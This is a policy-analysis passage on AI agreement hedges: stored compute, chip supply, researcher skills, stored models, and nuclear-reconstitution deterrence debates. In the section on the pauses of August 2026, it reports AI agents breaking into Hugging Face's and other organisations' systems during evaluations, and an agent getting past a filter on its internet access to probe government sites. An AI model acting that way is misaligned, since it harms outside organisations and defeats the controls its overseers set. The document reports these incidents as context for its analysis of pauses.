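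An empty site that already has power is worth keeping because a party that gave it up could wait years to power another. Connecting a new power source to the American grid took an average of five years in 2023, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, says it has sold out through 2028.

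Empty sites are also easy to recognise. Analysts concluded that buildings at Horinger were running because they saw moving fans on the cooling towers, water vapor above them and cars parked outside. Inspectors could confirm that a building has no chips by walking through it. They would also need to know where the owner could get chips quickly, because a site with a stock of chips in a nearby warehouse is only weeks or months from use.

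### Chip factories

Factories are the largest reserve of compute and usually the slowest to draw on. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how developers moved from renting a little compute to buying chips, then to building data centers and expanding chip production, with longer waits at each step. A factory that is already running can supply chips much faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or roughly 63,000 a day. At that rate, making the chips for a 400,000-chip cluster takes about a week, though the buyer still has to house and power them.

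AI chip output can't rise much at short notice. The chips need advanced processors, fast memory and a packaging process that joins the two, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain already under strain. Much of the American reserve of production capacity is also abroad, since Nvidia relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make its processors.

A chip factory costs nothing extra to keep ready as long as it has permitted customers. It would then resemble the American weapons laboratories, which stayed open after the Cold War, more than the plutonium plant at Rocky Flats, which closed. Inspection would also be fairly simple, because few factories can make the most advanced chips and auditors could count the chips as they left.

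### Starting without a site

A party with no compute in reserve also has to wait while it builds more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major operator typically needs about 24 months to get from an approved project to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude early planning and land permits. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months. Among the large sites that Epoch tracks, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

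The fastest case, the four-month build on which Finke bases his notice period, is much shorter. The table adds each starting delay to the length of the 5 × 10^26 run.

| Starting point | Delay before training | Run finished, 100,000 chips | Run finished, 400,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center serving customers | 1 week (assumed) | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| Stored chips and a powered building | Up to 3 months | Up to 8 months | Up to 4 months |
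| Finished building, once chips are secured | 3 to 5 months | 8 to 10 months | 4 to 6 months |
| No site, fastest build so far | 4 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| No site, typical American build | 24 months | 29 months | 25 months |

Extra chips help most when the party can start soon. For a data center that serves customers, quadrupling the chips cuts the total time from five months to six weeks. For a party that needs two years to build, quadrupling them saves about four months out of 29. The record build looks as quick as fitting out a finished building only because the 150 days allowed for fitting out is a cautious default. Few builders could count on matching that record.

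Finke derives a notice period from build times by assuming that the agreed limit is about what a single American data center contributes to a current frontier run. A country outside the agreement that had the chips would then need to build a site of that size. The fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months, but Finke uses the build time of the fastest completed frontier site, which gives a maximum notice period of four months. If the period were longer, the signatories might still be bound by the limits when the outsider's site opened.

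The outsider would also need between five weeks and five months to train, on the figures above, which gives the signatories some margin. They would lose that margin if they noticed the construction late or needed months to restart their own work. Finke also assumes that the signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's build-up, and that build times will not change. He warns that these times could shorten if builders got quicker at the smallest scale the agreement restricts.

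That warning matters a lot under a strict limit. An outsider would not need a frontier data center, since 1,000 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, and on Finke's reasoning even four months' notice would be too long. Scher and colleagues, who propose that limit, ask for 12 months. The departing state would spend the year helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves, and it would give up any right to AI infrastructure. Their notice period is meant to take away the leaver's reserve, whereas Finke wants to free the remaining parties in time. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

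### How a stored reserve ages

A sealed chip runs as fast after three years as it did on the first day, but the reserve loses value relative to the newer chips a rival can buy in the meantime. Epoch researchers studied 500 AI systems and found that performance per chip had grown by about 1.6 times a year, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. At that rate, one new chip does the work of about four chips stored three years earlier, so a reserve of 100,000 can do the work of about 24,000 new ones.

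The total supply grows faster because manufacturers also sell more chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued for three years, a reserve equal to one quarter's sales at the start would equal only about 6 percent of a quarter's sales at the end. The largest single sites have grown faster still. According to Epoch AI, the largest cluster in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has since doubled about every seven months. The current leader, Colossus 2, has more than a million.

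Stored chips may fall behind even faster at inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw compute. If developers relied on agents for much of the research in a restart, an old reserve would be less useful than its raw compute suggests.

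An American reserve would become outdated more slowly relative to Chinese chips. The strongest Huawei chip of 2026 delivers about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so H100s stored that year would still be faster.

All these rates come from a market without AI limits. If an agreement also slowed chip production, stored chips would keep more of their value. If it didn't restrict chip makers, a party would have to add about 60 percent to its reserve every year just to keep up as individual chips improved.

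### Chips bought for customers

Most of the compute that could serve as a hedge belongs to companies that bought it for other reasons. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers were probably using less than half of the chips in operation. The rest ran cloud services, smaller developers' models, and social media recommendation systems. One percent of the total sold, or 200,000 H100 equivalents, could complete the 5 × 10^26 run in about 72 days.

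Every country with many AI chips therefore has a hedge, even if its government never wanted one. It cannot give up the hedge without giving up the services that run on those chips. An agreement that capped training but let customers buy more inference would let the hedge grow each year. The AI Futures Project uses the term *dry tinder* for compute that builds up this way during a slowdown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats the growth of compute during a pause as a cause of shrinking response time.

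The usable reserve is smaller than the total stock of chips, since a large run works best on chips with fast connections between them, and the world's chips are spread across many sites and owners. Customers would also resist losing access to the chips. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which suggests there was little spare capacity. But a government could negotiate with a few firms rather than thousands. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

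### American and Chinese holdings

The United States has far more latent compute than China on every available measure.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of advanced AI clusters, 2025 | About 75% | 14% |
| Destination of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Over 70% (five largest owners) | Just over 5% |

The location figures come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The second row, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, includes chips that China makes itself. The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and both are large. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk,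 describes two estimates. One analyst counted about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and rented Western compute. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI companies needed and arrived at 2.8 million.

Even the lower figures leave China with enough chips for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and could complete one in roughly six months if Huawei's chips achieved the same 40 percent. They would probably achieve less, because their software is less mature. Colossus 2 could finish the same run in about two weeks. A Chinese hedge would therefore be enough to break an agreement but far too small to keep up with an American restart.

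The two countries also face different shortages. American companies have chips but are waiting for power. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. China could build powered sites without chips more easily than the United States could, but it would have trouble getting the chips to fill them.

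### What export controls do to China's hedge

American export controls restrict the chips China can buy and the machines and memory it could use to make its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. At that rate, Huawei would need about five and a half months to make enough chips for a 400,000-chip cluster, which Nvidia could supply in a week.

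Memory is the main bottleneck in China's AI chip production. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory chips in 2024 and 2025, in effect as a hedge against export controls, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. China therefore couldn't count on its factories for much new compute in the next few years and would have to rely on chips it already has.

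Export controls can limit new supplies but can't recover chips already in China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s, a stronger successor to the H100, in a single year would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. If Washington relaxed the controls to persuade Beijing to accept AI limits, it would also give Beijing a reserve of compute that it could keep after leaving the agreement. Rented compute is a weaker hedge for China because the host country could cut off access the day China left.

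The controls also make China's reserve harder to count. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Its low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Colossus 2 has in total. Chinese owners of smuggled chips would have good reason to hide them from inspectors, especially if they would lose any chips they declared.

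## Keeping trained staff, research programs and stored models

Chips are useful in a restart only if people can still train a frontier model on them. Companies can store much of their researchers' knowledge in code, papers and records of past runs. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, skill that nobody has fully put into words. For example, a researcher may sense early that a training run is going wrong, or know which small experiment will predict the result of a large one.

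Skill also belongs to teams, which break up when their members find other work. Training code goes out of date too, because it depends on other software and on particular chips. As these change, code left untouched for a few years will probably need repair, as will the programs that collect, clean and filter training data.

### What weapons designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked whether the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if everyone stopped designing them. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories and compared the histories of several national programs. They concluded that after a long enough gap, perhaps two generations, engineers would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even if they had the old documents.

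MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study, that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the job. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Although physicists had understood the basic idea of the weapon from the start, most of the extra work was practical engineering.

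Later programs struggled even when they had a design to copy. China reportedly gave Pakistan the design of a warhead it had tested in 1966, and Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs from abroad. By 1991 it had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but it had no final design and was short of skilled people.

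This evidence has weaknesses. Many of the designers opposed a test ban and had a motive to stress skills that only testing could maintain, though colleagues who favoured a ban agreed about those skills. The national programs also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, so the length of the programs doesn't show how long the design work took.

MacKenzie also warns against overstating the effect. Knowing that a weapon is possible focuses the effort of anyone who tries again, related industries teach some of the same skills, and a crude weapon might need less skill than a sophisticated one. The first two points apply even more strongly to AI, because frontier models are already known to work and thousands of companies would go on using similar methods under an agreement. A pause of a few years would therefore slow a restart but would not erase the skill.

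Even a pause of a few years can do damage that the people involved don't notice. During the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, American designers relied more on computer programs, and their confidence in the results grew as some senior staff left. One designer recalled that people began "to lose touch with reality". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the designers had severely underestimated how aging affected some warheads.

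Since the last American test in 1992, the laboratories have taught new designers through simulations and small experiments. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studies weapons scientists, found that their training had become longer and more formal. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to ways of preserving and teaching what its staff know, so keeping the 1963 promise to staff the laboratories well still takes active work. Some advocates of disarmament would rather let these skills fade. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that make disarmament hard to reverse.

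### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76 submarine warhead. The United States made it in the 1980s, then ended production and dismantled the plant in the 1990s, keeping only a pilot plant for small batches. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, found that when the National Nuclear Security Administration began to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had left.

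The NNSA knew the risk and planned for it. It allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, due to open in March 2005. Staff would practise in the pilot plant until then, and the agency would consider a substitute material. But the new plant, Y-12's first new manufacturing plant in 30 years, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules. The pilot plant lost its funding to other warhead programs after 2003 and got some back only in 2004. The agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

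In March 2007 engineers found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to the production problems and $23 million to the substitute, which the agency had revived. The remaining $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby for a year, partly so that its technicians would keep their skills.

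The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the normal difficulty of starting a complex process from nothing, which retirements had made worse. The Center, which favours arms reductions, read GAO's findings as proof of bad management, not missing expertise. The dates are consistent with both explanations. The agency had been producing good Fogbank since spring 2008, about two years after the plant opened, which is how long it had originally allowed for relearning. Losing the skill delayed production by roughly those two years, and because the plant opened late, the warhead schedule had room for only one year of relearning.

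*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 Los Alamos article cited in NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, traced the trouble remaking Fogbank to an impurity that the old process had left in the material and the new one removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records would have helped only if someone had happened to note it. An AI training recipe could also depend on something its developers never noticed, such as a quirk in how they filtered their data.

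### Germany's army of leaders

A small group that stays in practice can teach a much larger one. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, and banned tanks, military aircraft and the general staff. Enlisted men had to serve 12 years and new officers 25, so that Germany could not build a hidden reserve by giving large numbers of men short training.

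These rules gave the army a different kind of reserve. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded it from 1920 to 1926, could choose recruits carefully and train them for years. He had officers and soldiers learn the duties of the ranks above their own so that they could lead more men if the army grew. The treaty did not limit the number of sergeants and corporals, and the army had many. The Troop Office did much of the work of the banned general staff. Soldiers practised with dummy tanks, and a few trained secretly on real tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union.

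Germany began to expand the army in 1934 and brought back conscription in March 1935, announcing a force of 36 divisions and about 550,000 men. At the old ratio of officers to men, an army of that size needed 22,000 officers, more than five times what the treaty had allowed. The army promoted sergeants, took in police officers and recalled retired army officers. By September 1939 it could mobilise more than 100 divisions.

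The cadre shortened the expansion, but Germany still took more than four years to build that army, and generals complained that rapid growth was thinning out experienced leaders. Germany also had a reserve of millions of First World War veterans, which Seeckt had not created. Allied inspectors, who left in 1927, could count soldiers and look for forbidden weapons, but they could learn little from the count about how large an army those men could lead.

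An agreement that capped the number of AI researchers could have a similar effect. Each government would keep its best researchers, who could later train others. Former researchers in permitted companies would be the equivalent of the veterans.

### Work that an agreement could permit

AI researchers would need work that keeps up their skills, and safety research comes closest to frontier work. Researchers who study how models behave, or how to make them follow instructions, run and retrain models with many of the same tools that capability researchers use. Some of their results also make models more useful, since a model that follows instructions reliably can do more work. Safety research would give them less practice at designing and launching larger training runs.

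Inspectors who only counted chips could not tell safety research from forbidden work. They would have to read the code of experiments and test whether models became more capable. Even full access would not settle every case, because some research serves both purposes. Outsiders today have far less access than that. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, described in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence how METR prepared a 2026 report on the risk of losing control of AI. The evaluators had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, and they could not ask companies to describe their training in detail. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

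Training models below the limit gives a team practice at more of the process, including gathering data, choosing a design, running the training and fixing what breaks. The team can also find better algorithms, many of which would carry over to larger models. But under the 10^24 FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, the largest permitted run would be 500 times smaller than the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run. The team would therefore get no practice at keeping 100,000 chips working together, where failures and delays between machines are a much larger problem.

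Inspectors could check this work most easily, since they could compare the number of operations used with the limit, but they would find it harder to judge what a team had learned.

Researchers could also plan larger runs without carrying them out. A company might keep finished code, a chosen design and a prepared dataset, and start training on the day the agreement ended. This would cost little and could save weeks or months of preparation. It preserves the least skill of these options, though, because nobody finds out whether the plan works. Iraq's unfinished bomb designs and the overconfident American designers of 1961 both suggest that plans get less reliable the longer they go untested.

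An inspector would have almost no way to detect such planning. The evidence consists of documents and conversations, and a prepared dataset looks much like any other. The Soviet Union hid its preparations for the 1961 nuclear tests, which involved far more equipment than an AI company would need to plan a training run.

### Stored models as research staff

A company can also store AI models that do some of its researchers' work. Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the company can copy them exactly and run the model again years later. Two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up two terabytes and fit on a single drive. Weights are therefore the cheapest part of a hedge to keep and the hardest for an inspector to find.

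How much stored models add depends on how much research they can do. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models, supervised by staff, "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic had earlier estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

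Both companies produced these figures about their own products, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. More than half of the successful OpenAI tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The amount of code written is also a poor measure of progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

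*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), an independent study, supports a more cautious view. It tested AI agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that a stored model could replace engineers sooner than it could replace the people who judge whether a result is right.

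If a model that led 26 percent of the work saved 26 percent of the labour, which is a generous assumption, a company could restart with about three-quarters of its former staff. On the same assumption, a model stored in February would have replaced almost nobody. The size of this reserve would therefore depend largely on when an agreement froze development, and if the agreement let models improve, the reserve would grow without new hires.

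Each running copy of a stored model needs chips that could otherwise train the new model. A stored model also lacks information about software written after its training, unless its owner updates it. And a team that relied on stored models through a long pause, with no large training runs to check their output, could become as overconfident as the weapons designers who trusted their computer programs.

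### The pauses of August 2026

The closest evidence on restarting comes from AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that was meant to prepare its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding it for succeeding at practice tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

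Anthropic had also found that its models had broken into outside organisations during evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Each company stopped only some of its work and kept its researchers, its chips running and its paying customers. The dates show how long the pauses lasted, but not how long the teams then took to return to full speed. At most, they show that a company with everything in place can delay a major run and start it within weeks of deciding to pause.

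OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit its internet access. The company announced that it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident that it had added enough safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

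A company's researchers could wait a few weeks for a run to restart, but during a pause of several years many would leave for work they could publish or sell. Newcomers would never have seen a frontier run. The company would have to pay a standby team that earned it nothing, as the NNSA paid for one at Pantex. Its managers would be tempted to cut this cost, as the American government cut spending on its readiness for atmospheric tests. The company would also restart on older chips with older code, whereas in August everything was only weeks old.

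### Total research transparency

*Plan A* would reduce each side's private reserve of knowledge by making most of it public. In its supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the AI Futures Project recommends *total research transparency*. Companies would publish nearly all their code, algorithms and documentation, but keep model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information secret.

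Companies would do all their training and experiments in research data centers monitored by American and Chinese auditors. Other data centers would only run approved models for customers. Each research center would keep its model weights and other secrets in a database that no person could view. A second database would hold everything else, including code and the written reasoning of AI systems. Anyone could request material from it, and whatever left the building would go into a public record.

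A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make it hard to steal weights. Copying out the two-terabyte model would take 23 days and fill the whole channel, while other users were bidding for the same capacity. Members of the public could also buy computing time inside the center and experiment on the newest models. That would spread tacit knowledge as well as documents, because outsiders would get the hands-on practice that only company staff get now.

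The AI Futures Project compared this scheme with three others and estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak under each scheme that allowed new training.

| Scheme | Who sees the methods | Progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside secure sites; the public may get redacted reports | About 47% |
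| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send information out | About 14% |
| Ban on compute-intensive AI research | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No estimate |

The group calls these figures very rough and notes that its members are not security experts. Total transparency falls short of 100 percent because some progress comes from better training data, which would remain secret. Filtered transparency still leaks almost half because researchers who go home can remember an algorithm. If the estimates are about right, a government that lets its researchers go home would leak only another 20 percentage points by publishing everything.

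The AI Futures Project accepts that published methods would probably reach secret projects. It would respond mainly by limiting how many new methods anyone develops, and it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert work. A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A* post objected that new techniques might make models whose weights are already public dangerously capable. The commenter also thought the group had underrated the advantage of being first, which would still give companies a reason to race. If both sides had agreed not to use a published method, a party that left the agreement could adopt it immediately.

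Neither country could secretly stockpile methods inside the monitored centers, although the logs would not show plans that researchers made elsewhere. The United States would give up more than China because it is ahead. The METR staff member writing in Planned Obsolescence favours the idea but thinks it would mean forcing powerful companies to wipe out very valuable intellectual property and giving up "a huge chunk" of the American lead. With a smaller lead, the United States would need a faster restart or more chips to be equally safe.

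Chips would then count for more in any race after a collapse. That strengthens an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, relayed in *Additional research for Plan A*, that the plan adds dry tinder for such a race. Model weights would also matter more, because they would be among the few things each side still held privately, and the better model would give its owner more research help from the first day.

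## Whether readiness to rebuild deters a rival from leaving

Chips, staff and stored models would help a party recover after a rival's exit. Supporters of a hedge often make a larger claim, which is that it would keep the rival from leaving at all. That claim has four steps:

1. The rival will leave only if it expects a lasting lead.
2. A party that can restart quickly denies it that lead.
3. The rival knows that the party can restart quickly.
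4. The rival believes that the party would do so.

Each step can fail. The rival may want something other than a lead, such as faster economic growth, or it may leave because it thinks the other side is about to. A short lead may be enough if the rival can use it to do something irreversible. The rival may destroy the other party's reserve before it can be used, or the restart may be too slow. To prove that a reserve works, its owner has to show it, which also tells the rival what to attack. The rival may also doubt that the owner would act in time. Kennedy's government hesitated for months before it resumed atmospheric tests, and later governments let the program for resuming them decline.

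Nuclear strategists have argued about these steps since 1946. If every state gave up its nuclear weapons, some would still know how to make them, and the rest would need a reason to think that nobody would make them again.

### Deterrence without weapons

In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, traces the idea that the ability to rebuild can deter to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of March 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international authority. The report's drafters accepted that the authority could not defend a plant against the host country's army, so they proposed spreading the plants among the main powers. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs, and the first would gain no lasting advantage.

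The plan failed at the United Nations, but in 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn revived part of its logic. He thought that a country able to mobilise its weapons industry quickly could accept arms control more safely, because the prospect of a fast arms race would remove Moscow's incentive to cheat.

Jonathan Schell took the idea furthest in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without first creating a world government, which he thought the world had no interest in. He argued that the knowledge of how to build the weapons, which nobody can erase, would itself protect the agreement. A state that suddenly built an arsenal would soon face other states that had done the same, so that, in Schell's phrase, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". The treaty would therefore permit and regulate preparations for manufacture, keeping each power at a defined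 state of readiness.

People disagreed from the start about how quickly the factories could work. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in October 1984, a reader, John Clarke, wrote that Schell hoped technical experts could confirm a rearmament time of about a month. Lord Zuckerman, a former scientific adviser to the British government who had reviewed the book, replied that no country could rearm in a month after getting rid of all its weapons. He gave no evidence, but later American trouble making Fogbank and plutonium pits supports him, at least for warheads as sophisticated as those of the Cold War.

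Later proposals kept more in reserve. A 1993 RAND Corporation study proposed letting the major powers keep a small number of weapons and plan to rebuild many hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months. Michael Mazarr edited a 1997 book on what he called *virtual nuclear arsenals*. States would take their weapons apart but keep the missiles, guidance sets, warheads and nuclear material, so they could reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks.

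| Proposal | What states would keep | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal Report, 1946 | Internationally owned plants on their own soil | Not given |
| Schell, 1984 | Regulated preparations for manufacture | About a month, he hoped |
| RAND, 1993 | A few weapons and the means to make many more | Months, for hundreds or more |
| Mazarr, 1997 | Dismantled weapons | Days or weeks, for a few dozen |

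Mazarr's stored parts resemble sealed AI chips, which need only power and testing. Schell's factories are more like a research team that has stopped training large models but could start again. The 1946 plan resembles *Plan A*, in which auditors from both countries would watch the research data centers but could not physically stop the host government from taking one over.

### The race to rebuild

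The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to create nuclear deterrence theory, thought that Schell's world would be dangerous. *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling 2009) starts from a point that Schell shared. Both held that whether a country "has" the bomb is a matter of degree, and that the useful answer is a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two, and Schelling guessed that India, which had since tested weapons, might need a few weeks.

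Schelling objected to what these schedules would do in a crisis. If a major war looked likely, every government would have to assume that the others were rebuilding, and would rebuild too. The first to finish could attack its enemies' laboratories while it went on arming. It could threaten a nuclear attack unless they stopped and let its inspectors search for their material and scientists. Or it could strike the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. He added that each government would call this self-defense. He expected a "nervous world" in which former nuclear powers kept rebuilding plans on a hair trigger, with targets already chosen in other countries.

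Schelling also saw that the capacity to rebuild could deter, since former nuclear powers might make it known that they would promptly match any rearmament. But matching it could mean rushing to get a weapon to use on the other side's nuclear facilities, so the threat could also start a race. As a way out, he suggested a quick "rearmament agreement" under which all sides would build small arsenals, monitored by the inspectors already in place. The AI Futures Project's plan for a smaller agreed stock of compute after an agreement collapses follows the same reasoning.

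Kahn had similar worries, although he favoured reserves. He feared that a side with a clear lead in rearmament might think it would be doing the world a service by ending the race, and that the surest way to do so would be to stop its opponent. He also thought a total ban was more fragile than a limit, since a dozen hidden warheads could be decisive if no one else had any but would hardly matter among thousands. Likewise, a very low cap on AI training makes a small secret run more valuable.

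Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons kept the peace, argued that only finished weapons could deter, not the factories that make them. He imagined an aggressor who seizes a city such as Hamburg before anyone has rebuilt an arsenal, then dares the others to start a nuclear war to get it back. Weapons experts whom Ford interviewed at American laboratories similarly feared that an attacker could plan a war short enough to end before its victim had finished rebuilding. Waltz also expected countries to worry constantly about falling behind in production speed, which would start an arms race in readiness to rebuild.

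The political scientist Charles Glaser, a critic of disarmament proposals since the 1990s, concluded that a system would be stable only if the parties could rearm at equal speed and detect a breakout early, and if their means of rearming could survive an attack. He also thought slow rearmament would help, because a head start of a few weeks matters less when the race takes years. This conflicts with Schell's hope for a one-month restart. If Glaser is right, an agreement on AI should try to slow both sides' restarts equally before it lets either speed up.

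Glaser did not expect states to meet these conditions. Some supporters of disarmament had argued that uncertainty would help, since a state thinking of leaving could not be sure of winning the race. Glaser answered that a government afraid of its rival would not rely on the rival's doubts for its safety. He also thought that if relations ever became good enough for states to accept this risk, those states would already be so secure that disarmament would add little.

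### Replies to the critics

Mazarr replied that a race to rebuild need not end in an attack, because states were highly unlikely to plan to fire weapons as soon as they had assembled them. Ford found little basis for this confidence, arguing that the winner would have a strong reason to use its brief monopoly, whatever its peacetime doctrine, unless the loser's means of rebuilding could survive a strike.

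Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned to take nuclear forces off alert, argued that a race would pass through a period in which each side had some weapons ready, and that these, together with others safely in storage, would stabilize the rest of the process. Ford pointed out that this was a large concession, because if ready weapons stabilize a crisis, that is a reason to keep them in the first place.

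Bollfrass (2009), who worked on a nuclear abolition project at the Stimson Center in Washington, challenged Schelling's view of the bomb itself in *Freezer Burn, Part II*. Drawing on the writer Ward Wilson, he argued that destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. He thought governments that had given up nuclear weapons would already have accepted this view and agreed on a swift conventional response to any violation. They would therefore weigh the consequences before rearming and would not panic at the first report that a rival was doing so.

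This reply works only if leaders at the time share Bollfrass's view that a few warheads could not decide a war. A government that believed they could would race for them, even if it were mistaken. Bollfrass also assumes the political change that would make abolition possible, and Glaser's objection was that abolition would add little after such a change.

Schell defended his position again in the debate that followed George Perkovich and James Acton's study of abolition, which did not cover what would happen if a great power broke the agreement. In *The Power of Abolition*, he answered that if Russia did so, other countries could stop it only by returning to nuclear arms themselves. He put more weight on political commitment than he had in 1984. He thought that if all the nuclear powers staked their security on abolition, they would act together against any holdout.

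*Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (Ford, 2010) added practical difficulties. An enemy could stop a complex production process by destroying one essential step. A country would therefore need spare plants spread over a wide area, but the United States had spent two decades merging its plants to save money. Once one state began to rebuild, several others might follow at the same time. Ford also suspected that dictatorships would find it easier than democracies to keep paying for an unused capability, which would make the United States more likely than a dictatorship to let its hedge decay.

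An American AI reserve would share the problem of the missing spare plant, because it would depend heavily on large, visible data centers and on one Taiwanese processor manufacturer.

The critics have the better case about crises, because none of the replies explains why a government that expected war would wait for its rival to finish rebuilding. Schell's argument is stronger in calmer times, when a state deciding whether to leave an agreement it finds tolerable has time to think about how the others would respond. Ford reached roughly this position. He doubted that the ability to rebuild could support a world with no nuclear weapons, but he thought it could replace some reserve warheads while real arsenals remained.

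### States that could build the bomb but have not

About three dozen countries had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons by 1997, according to the foreword to Mazarr's book. Political scientists call this ability *nuclear latency*. We can use it to check the theory against events, although these countries did not maintain it as a hedge against another country's exit from a treaty.

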